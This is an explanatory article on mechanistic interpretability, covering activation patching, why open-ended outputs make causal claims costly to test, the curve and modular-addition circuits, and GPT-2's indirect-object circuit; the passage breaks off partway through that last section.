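# Why mechanistic claims get harder when a model's output space is open-ended

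## What a mechanistic explanation needs from a model's output

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by working out how its internal parts produce it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, set by training rather than by a programmer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people design the training procedure but do not choose what the network learns from it.

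A mechanistic claim is a statement of which internal parts of a network cause a behaviour and how. Researchers test one by disturbing those parts and checking whether the behaviour changes, so they must define the behaviour and measure how much of it occurred. This is easy in a closed output space, where the answers that count are a short list fixed in advance. It is much harder when the output space is open-ended, because the model may produce any text or sequence of actions, and many different outputs count as the same behaviour.

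### Models and their parts

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a raw score, called a logit, to every label on a fixed list. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A classifier with a thousand labels has a thousand possible answers, and its designers chose all of them before training.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, explain for newcomers. To produce text, a program picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of one-step probabilities:

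$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues used this factorisation for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Interpretability researchers have often studied its smallest version, GPT-2 small.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes an action, such as a search query or a click, and a program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one run.

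A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a given input. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token has a running list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, while blocks called MLPs transform the information at a single position. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied these heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* to trace how the model chooses between two names.

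Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features, which are directions or units in activation space that stand for a recognisable concept. The word "dog" might activate features for animals, pets and four-legged things. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts the concept and changing that activation changes the behaviour associated with the concept.

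A circuit is a small set of connected components said to carry out a behaviour. Rai and colleagues give the example of two attention heads that together continue a repeated phrase. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", one head records that "urs" came after "D". When "D" appears again, the other head uses that record to raise the probability of "urs".

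Some tools, such as probes, read a model's activations without changing them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, and it can succeed without showing what causes what. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a probe that predicts from one layer whether a model will refuse a request. The information is present at that layer, but the layer may not cause the refusal, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires an intervention.

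### Activation patching

The usual intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding one from another to see whether the output changes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls it the primary tool of the field.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If this makes "Paris" more likely, that component matters for producing the answer.

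Let $M$ be the outcome measure, the single number that says how much of the behaviour there was. Write $M(x)$ for its value in a normal run on prompt $x$, and $M(x;\, c \leftarrow a')$ for its value when component $c$ takes the activation $a'$ from the other run. The patching effect of $c$ is

$$E(c) = M(x;\, c \leftarrow a') - M(x)$$

Researchers often divide this effect by the gap in $M$ between the two unpatched runs, so that 0 means the patch left $M$ unchanged and 1 means it changed $M$ by the full gap. For example, suppose $M$ is $-4$ on the Colosseum prompt, $+4$ on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and $-2$ after the patch. The effect is 2, and the normalised effect is 2/8, or 0.25.

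The direction of a patch determines what it tests. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions. Restoring a behaviour in a run that lacks it tests whether a component is sufficient, while breaking the behaviour in a run that has it tests whether the component is necessary. If a behaviour needs two heads at once, restoring either alone has no effect, but breaking either disrupts the behaviour. If one head can stand in for the other, restoring either is enough, but breaking only one has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit.

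According to Joshi and colleagues, even a well-run patching experiment supports only a claim about how an edit changes a chosen measure over a chosen set of prompts.

### What a short list of answers supplies

So the formula needs an $M$ and a second run to copy from. Both are easy to get when the output space is closed.

The ready-made $M$ is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than the alternatives. It cancels out the effects of components that raise both answers equally, such as one that only signals that a city should come next. It also fits how a transformer works, since components add their outputs together and each contributes a roughly fixed amount to the difference. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage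 point or by 40, depending on where it started. One known flaw of the logit difference is that a patch that simply damages the model will lower the logit of the favoured wrong answer and look like a partial success. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

Closed tasks also make it easy to build matched pairs, two inputs that differ in one controlled respect and have different correct answers. Changing the Colosseum to the Louvre varies only the landmark, while changing "is in the city of" to "is in the country of" varies which fact the model must recall. Patching only tests the difference between the two prompts, so a pair that swaps Angela Merkel for Joe Biden will find components that track the person and miss any that determine that the answer should be a country. A common substitute for a matched pair is to corrupt the prompt with random noise. Zhang and Nanda found that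 on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, noise gave a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping in a similar landmark, which made the facts seem much more sharply localized.

When a task has a fixed set of answers, the researcher also knows every rival to a given answer. If the answers are the ten digits and a patch lowers the score of "seven", the researcher can see exactly which digit gained. An explanation can still be wrong about one of the other nine, but no answer is left out because nobody thought of it.

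Finally, the model produces the answer in one forward pass, a single computation from input to logits. The same input gives the same logits every time, and everything that caused the answer lies inside one fixed graph of components. Current methods depend heavily on this. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-discovery techniques explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviours that span many tokens remain hard to summarise.

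Meeting these needs makes a claim testable, but not general. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that rephrasing a task's prompts changes the circuit a method discovers, because different templates tend to activate different circuits.

### When the output is free text

Now suppose the question is whether a model flatters its user. There is no flattery token whose logit one could read off. A flattering reply can open in thousands of ways, and the flattery may sit in the third sentence. What the researcher wants is the expected value of a judged property over the responses the model might give:

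$$M(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[J(y)] = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, J(y)$$

Here $J(y)$ is a judge's verdict on response $y$, for example 1 if the response flatters and 0 if it does not. The sum runs over every possible response, so it can't be computed directly. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows $50{,}257^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, strings of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish with almost no probability, but even the sensible ones are too numerous to list. The researcher therefore has to sample responses and average the verdicts.

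Verdicts on free text come from either a person or a model judge, a language model that scores the text for a property. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) describes such judgments as expensive, subjective and difficult to align with internal activations. Searching for a telltale phrase is less expensive, and "As an AI" does identify some refusals, but the paper considers such proxies insufficient for flattery or literary style. A yes-or-no verdict can also miss small effects. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against all-or-nothing measures when searching for components, since many components usually contribute a little and a modest contribution may never change the verdict.

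Averaging over many samples brings the gradations back, at a price that is easy to work out. Suppose half of a model's responses have the property, and patching some head changes that share by 5 percentage points. The researcher wants a 5% significance level (a head with no effect raises a false alarm one time in twenty) and 80% power (a real effect of that size shows up four times in five). The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of samples for each condition:

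$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads then takes about 226,000 generations, plus one unpatched batch for comparison. At a 5% significance level, about seven of the 144 heads would appear to have an effect even if none did. A threshold strict enough to account for these false positives requires roughly 3,900 samples per head, or 560,000 in total.

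For comparison, Zhang and Nanda averaged their two-name experiments over 500 prompts, which takes 72,000 patched forward passes for 144 heads. At 100 tokens per response, 226,000 generations take more than 22 million passes, and a judge then has to read the results. This is feasible for a model as small as GPT-2, but the workload grows quickly with larger models and is larger still for agents, where one sample is an entire trajectory.

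Big effects take far fewer samples to detect. A 20-point change needs only about 100 per condition. But single components seldom have big effects, and small experiments can detect only big ones. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), the researchers patched an activation at one step and let the model go on writing. They ran 3 trials on each of 8 prompts, for 24 trials per condition. By the formula above, with a baseline near one half, 24 trials per condition can reliably detect a change of about 40 points.

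Attribution patching, a well-known shortcut for closed tasks, estimates the effect of every component at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. It calculates how $M$ would respond to a tiny change in each activation, so it needs an $M$ that varies smoothly, which a verdict on sampled text does not.

Two matched prompts can line up token for token, but the responses to them will not, so after a few words there may be no corresponding position to copy activations from. Each word the model generates also depends on the words before it. A head might matter only because it influenced the opening word, with the rest of the flattery following from that word. The change in the final verdict would look the same if the head had influenced the flattery throughout.

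### A language model is also a classifier

Whether a question about a model's output is closed depends on the question as well as on the architecture. An image classifier's output allows only closed questions, but a language model's output allows both closed and open ones. At each step, a language model is itself a classifier with the next token as the label, and GPT-2 has 50,257 labels. If the question is which of two tokens GPT-2 gives the higher logit after a given prompt, the logit difference, the matched pairs, the list of rivals and the single forward pass are all available again. They are not available if the question is whether GPT-2's stories tend to be sad.

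Researchers can replace an open question with a closed one. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies how a model cites its sources by measuring the logit difference between an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. It uses only examples that share one template and in which the two runs being compared clearly favour opposite tokens. This gives a clean measure of whether a citation begins at that point, but not of whether the cited document supports the sentence.

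A longer answer does not by itself make the output space open-ended. The answers in *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values off bar charts, are numbers that can run to several tokens. The researchers fed the model each complete answer, summed its tokens' log-probabilities, and subtracted the counterfactual answer's total from the original answer's. This still compares two known answers. A flattering reply of the same length is different because many other strings would also have counted as flattery. One can score a whole written response the same way, against a single fixed alternative and without sampling, but the measurement then covers only those two texts. Extending it to the other ways the model might have flattered takes further evidence.

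## Classifiers with a fixed list of labels: an image network and a network that adds

Barez and colleagues trace modern work on the insides of neural networks to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. They found that its first layers responded to edges and its deeper layers to more complex patterns. In 2023, researchers worked out most of the algorithm inside a far smaller network, a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Both networks pick one label from a fixed list in a single forward pass.

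### Heatmaps for one label

A saliency map is a heatmap over the pixels of an image, showing which of them affect a classifier's score for a chosen label. In the simplest version, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), the heat at pixel $i$ is

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial z_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $z_k(x)$ is the logit of label $k$ on image $x$. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the logit a lot. The formula needs a $k$, and a classifier supplies one for every label, so a researcher can also draw a second map for any rival label and compare the two.

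Heatmaps had a memorable success with horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a classifier that sorted photographs into twenty categories. They used a method that passes a label's score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. For many horse pictures, much of the heat fell on a line of text in the corner, the tag of a photographer's archive. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset carried it. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer labelled the picture a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it did. The heatmap suggested where to look, and the cutting and pasting showed that the tag caused the label. (The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique than deep networks, though the method works on both.)

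However, a heatmap can look right without reflecting what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which no longer matched the images. A map that reflects what the network has learned ought to change in both tests. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that draws sharper pictures, changed very little. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the object without using a classifier. Anyone judging by eye would probably have preferred the Guided Backpropagation maps because they were sharper.

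Pixels are also an awkward unit for many questions. If someone wants to know whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", a map with heat on the zebra's flank doesn't settle whether the stripes, the colour or the shape was responsible. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors for this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), and the method goes by the name TCAV. The researcher collects pictures of stripes and some random pictures, runs them all through the network, and trains a linear probe to separate their activations at one layer. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the boundary points towards "striped". For each zebra picture $x$ with activations $h(x)$ at that layer, the researcher then calculates

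$$S(x) = \nabla_h\, z_{\text{zebra}}(h(x)) \cdot v$$

which is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. Repeating the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones shows what score to expect by chance.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a task where they could check its answers. They trained networks on pictures with captions printed on them, some of them wrong, then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on the text rather than the image. TCAV scores closely matched these measurements. People using only saliency maps correctly identified whether the caption or the image was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

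### Curves in InceptionV1

TCAV and saliency maps connect an image to a label without describing the computation in between. To describe that computation, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) proposes that features are the basic units of a network and that weights connect them into circuits. The paper mainly studies InceptionV1, a 2014 Google image classifier with a thousand labels. One of its circuits combines window and wheel detectors into a car detector, which responds to windows near the top and wheels near the bottom.

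The most thorough work studied simpler features. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten neurons in one layer, each of which responds to curves of a particular orientation. Feature visualisation, which starts from noise and adjusts an image until a neuron fires as strongly as possible, produced curves every time. This method doesn't show how a neuron responds to ordinary pictures, so Cammarata labelled more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. Many of the pictures that activated one neuron most strongly were clocks, and a researcher who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector. Over the whole range of activations, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of that neuron's average activation. The rest was partly labelling error, because after hundreds of images Cammarata could no longer tell faint curves from afterimages.

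The researchers got cleaner evidence from curves they drew themselves, because they could vary one property at a time. Some drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on real photographs, and colour and brightness made little difference. But changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice could move the activation by several standard deviations. So although "detects curves" is a good summary of the neuron, it doesn't reliably predict the neuron's exact output.

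For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then read the algorithm off InceptionV1's weights, which assemble curves from lines and edges, and wrote the weights of an artificial version by hand, without any training. On synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons approximated the natural ones. This test is demanding because a missing step that could go unnoticed in a verbal explanation would show up in a handmade network, but it only measures approximate agreement on drawings.

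The curve work made little use of the thousand labels. The outcome it measured was the activation of one neuron, which every image produces in a single pass. This target was simpler than the network's actual output, so the researchers could study it exhaustively, but their explanation left out most of the steps from a curve to a label such as "pickup truck".

Later experiments tested whether feature visualisations help people as much as they seem to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) asked participants which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing feature visualisations and 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs that activate the unit. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding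 of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task, in which participants judged which of two positions for a grey square covering part of an image would change the activation more. They were right 60% of the time without visualisations and about two-thirds of the time with them, and photographs helped as much. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine vision models using more than 130,000 human responses. None of the newer models had units that were easier to interpret than InceptionV1's, and some had units that were harder to interpret.

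The neurons may have been the wrong unit to study. *Curve Detectors* noted gaps in the range of orientations that the ten neurons cover. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features in a large dictionary, and found more curve detectors that filled the gaps. Nobody could have found these by inspecting neurons one at a time. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to vision transformers in *Prisma* and found that good dictionaries for vision can need many more features active at once than dictionaries for language, which makes each explanation longer.

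### A network that adds

Researchers can follow the computation from input to label when the task is small enough. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The network reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible remainders. There are $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible inputs. The network trained on 30% of them and learned to answer the others almost perfectly.

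A clock face does the same kind of sum: three hours after 10 is 1, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. The network likewise turns each number into an angle. It uses several angular speeds at once, called frequencies. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$, so that the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle $k$ times. The embedding (the first set of weights, which turns tokens into activations) supplies the sine and cosine of $wa$ and $wb$. On Nanda and colleagues' account, the attention heads and the MLP then combine them:

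$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output weights hold a cosine and a sine for each label $c$, and use them to compare the summed angle with that label's own:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The logit of $c$ is a weighted sum of these terms over the frequencies.

The correct remainder scores highest because the cosine at every frequency peaks there. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that $k(a+b-c)$ is a multiple of 113. Because 113 is prime and $k$ is smaller than 113, $a+b-c$ must itself be a multiple of 113, which makes $c$ the remainder.

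One frequency would therefore be enough in exact arithmetic, but the lead would be tiny. For frequency $k$, the runner-up is the label for which $k(a+b-c)$ misses a multiple of 113 by one, and its cosine is $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.9985. Different frequencies have different runners-up, so adding them together leaves the peak in place and lowers the rivals. Addition modulo 7 is small enough to show in full. For $5+4$, the remainder is 2:

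| Label $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The lead grows from 0.38 with one frequency to 1.60 with two. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are 16 away from it, score 2.59.

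The network needs only a few of the 56 distinct frequencies available. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. For 113 labels, their inequality implies that four frequencies drawn at random give the right label at least an even chance of outscoring every other label by more than a tenth of its own score.

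The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. Nanda and colleagues fitted the cosine formula to all 1.44 million logits (one for each pair of input and label). With one free coefficient for each of the five frequencies, it explained 95% of the variance. Deleting any of these frequencies from the logits made the network's loss (its error score) much higher, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. The output weights use ten directions from the MLP, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among the 113 labels would give.

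The explanation also accounted for grokking, in which the network fits its training examples early but does badly on all others for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before suddenly improving. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network depended on its five frequencies throughout training, and found that the circuit formed gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, before the sudden improvement. The improvement came when training removed the remaining memorised answers.

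The analysis relied heavily on the fixed list of labels. To find the frequencies in the output weights, the researchers ran a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, across the 113 labels. This makes sense only because remainders, unlike ImageNet's labels, have a natural order around a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which treats the task as classification with one class per remainder, notes that a general theory of classifiers predicts $P-1$ dimensions for $P$ labels, whereas addition networks arrange their labels in a two-dimensional circle. The small input space also helped, because anyone can run all 12,769 sums and doesn't have to worry about whether the test prompts are representative.

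A task can have a fixed list of answers even when its output looks open-ended. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studied an image generator that answers sums by producing a picture. In the simplest setting, each remainder had one fixed picture, so the researchers could look for the direction associated with the correct picture, as Nanda and colleagues had done for the correct label. They found the same trigonometric identities.

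### Disagreement about the middle

Within months there was a rival account. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and argued that some networks use a different one, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and the average falls inside the circle. Its logits follow

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

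The second factor is the Clock formula, so the same label scores highest. The first factor shrinks that label's lead when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though their sums differ. Using several frequencies solves this problem, because a pair that is opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they fixed to be uniform. When they kept only one circle of the uniform network's embedding, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They classified the standard transformer as a Clock.

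Later work casts doubt on that division. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network thought to use the Pizza algorithm. They found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its complete logits, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. The network's neurons also carried a weaker second frequency, twice the main one, which compensated for the Pizza algorithm's difficulty with opposite numbers. Yip and colleagues also explained the MLP, which earlier work had described only by its inputs and outputs. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximate integral, and the total gives the required cosine.

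In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own Clock and Pizza networks and looked at the inputs to the first layer of neurons. In both, the inputs for a given frequency lay on a flat disc, as the Pizza account predicts, with two dimensions covering more than 99% of the variance. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the two architectures implement the same algorithm and that the Clock circuit, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally. The networks they trained themselves added modulo 59 rather than 113. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still builds on the Clock as the known mechanism of Nanda and colleagues' network.

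Everyone in this dispute accepts that the network represents its inputs on circles at the start and, roughly, that it computes cosines at the end. They disagree about how it gets from two angles to their sum. Testing every input can't settle this, because both proposed algorithms give the correct sums, so the argument has relied on the sizes of the logits and on activations in the middle of the network. If a complete table of inputs and outputs can't identify the algorithm in a one-layer model, an explanation's agreement with a sample of outputs is weak evidence about the mechanism in a larger one.

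### Turning an explanation into a proof

Trying to prove something with an explanation can show how much the explanation leaves out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

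The obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, which takes roughly $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. An explanation of how the network works makes shorter proofs possible. Gross and colleagues showed that if one of these networks is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated sequences built from them. Checking only the simple ones takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that relies on more of the explanation takes only $2^{21}$ operations but lowers the guarantee to 70.2%.

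The choice of proof doesn't change how accurate the networks are. The guarantee falls because the proof must assume the worst about every part that the explanation doesn't cover. A vague explanation therefore gives either a long proof or a weak guarantee, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. This is about as strict a standard as exists for closed tasks, because a proof covers every way of replacing the unexplained parts, while an ablation tests one particular way.

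*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to group operations, a family that includes modular addition. Yip and colleagues used the same standard for their account of the MLP. They proved that its relative error, the gap between the neurons' total and the ideal integral, was at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. A bound of 1 would have been uninformative, so the explanation carries some information. But the actual error, which they measured by running every input, was only 0.03 to 0.05, so most of the network's precision remains unexplained by this standard.

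The slack gets worse as networks grow. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices in a row, each with a small error, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors in a network don't accumulate. If so, proofs for deep networks will need either far better explanations or a weaker standard than the worst case.

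Their method can in principle handle any behaviour with a formal specification. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, the specification is just that the logit of the right label must exceed the other 63. Someone would have to write a specification of flattery before the method could be applied to it.

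## Choosing between two names: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The adding network's designers gave it 113 possible answers, but GPT-2 small can continue a sentence with any of 50,257 tokens, so researchers who want a short list of answers have to construct one. Wang and colleagues did this with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the last clause and Mary, who receives the drink, is its indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. By 2024 the circuit they described was the most studied in any language model, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders noted in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024).

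Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates, used each with the two names in either order, and filled them from lists of 100 first names and 20 common places and objects. Every name, place and object is a single token, so sentences from the same template line up word for word. Each prompt stops just before the indirect object. They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", leaving out the other 50,255 logits. Across 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

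### Finding the repeated name and copying the other one

A person could do the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appears twice, and writing the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads:

| Heads | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Find the earlier "John" from the second one |
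| Previous-token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction | 4 | Use that mark to find the earlier "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the usual name movers fail |

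"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component, while path patching changes it only for one chosen destination. This makes it possible to distinguish heads that write the answer directly from heads that act through other heads.

The name mover heads raise the logit difference most directly. At the last word of the prompt, "to", they put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, the researchers passed the activations of various names through each head's weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

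The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) make the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. They attend from "to" back to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries. They pass on information from the duplicate-token and induction heads, which are active at the second "John". Induction heads also produce the "Dursley" completion described earlier, but here they supply a pointer to the first "John" instead of predicting the next word.

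The S-inhibition heads pass on two things: the name "John", and the position of its first appearance. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. With the position correct but the name random, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the name correct but the position pointing to Mary, it fell to −0.99, so the model now favoured John. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried:

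$$d \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

Here $d$ is the logit difference. Each signal $s$ is 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 when the name is random. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because it covers what information the heads pass on as well as whether they matter.

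When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because backup heads began copying the name instead. They suspect that this comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The negative name movers are also hard to explain, but the researchers speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

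### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated (disabled) every head outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Setting the outputs to zero could have disrupted the model for irrelevant reasons, since later components may rely on their usual values. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference.

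Faithfulness requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

However, a circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model has two independent ways to find the answer, either of them alone will reproduce its behaviour. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

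$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "without $K$". There are far too many sets to try them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but when the researchers searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time to $K$, it reached 3.09. That is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit fails this test badly. The sets they found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

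A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head, "Interpretability in the Wild" looks for a set of other heads in the circuit such that, once they are removed, removing this head as well changes the logit difference between the two names. Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads or a few weaker ones. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so it matched the model better than the full circuit did. It did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, although the search for bad cases found similarly large gaps for both circuits. A researcher who relied on faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete explanation.

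None of these tests covers the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. When they disabled every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore explain how information moves between words, but leave much of the processing in between unexplained.

The circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last sentence, the model wrongly favoured John 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do with the extra Mary.

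### Whether a name comes next at all

Before choosing between Mary and John, GPT-2 has to treat a name as a likely next word. "John gave a drink to" could also continue with "the", "his" or "a". The probability of the right answer therefore has two factors:

$$P(\text{Mary}) = \big[P(\text{Mary}) + P(\text{John})\big] \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

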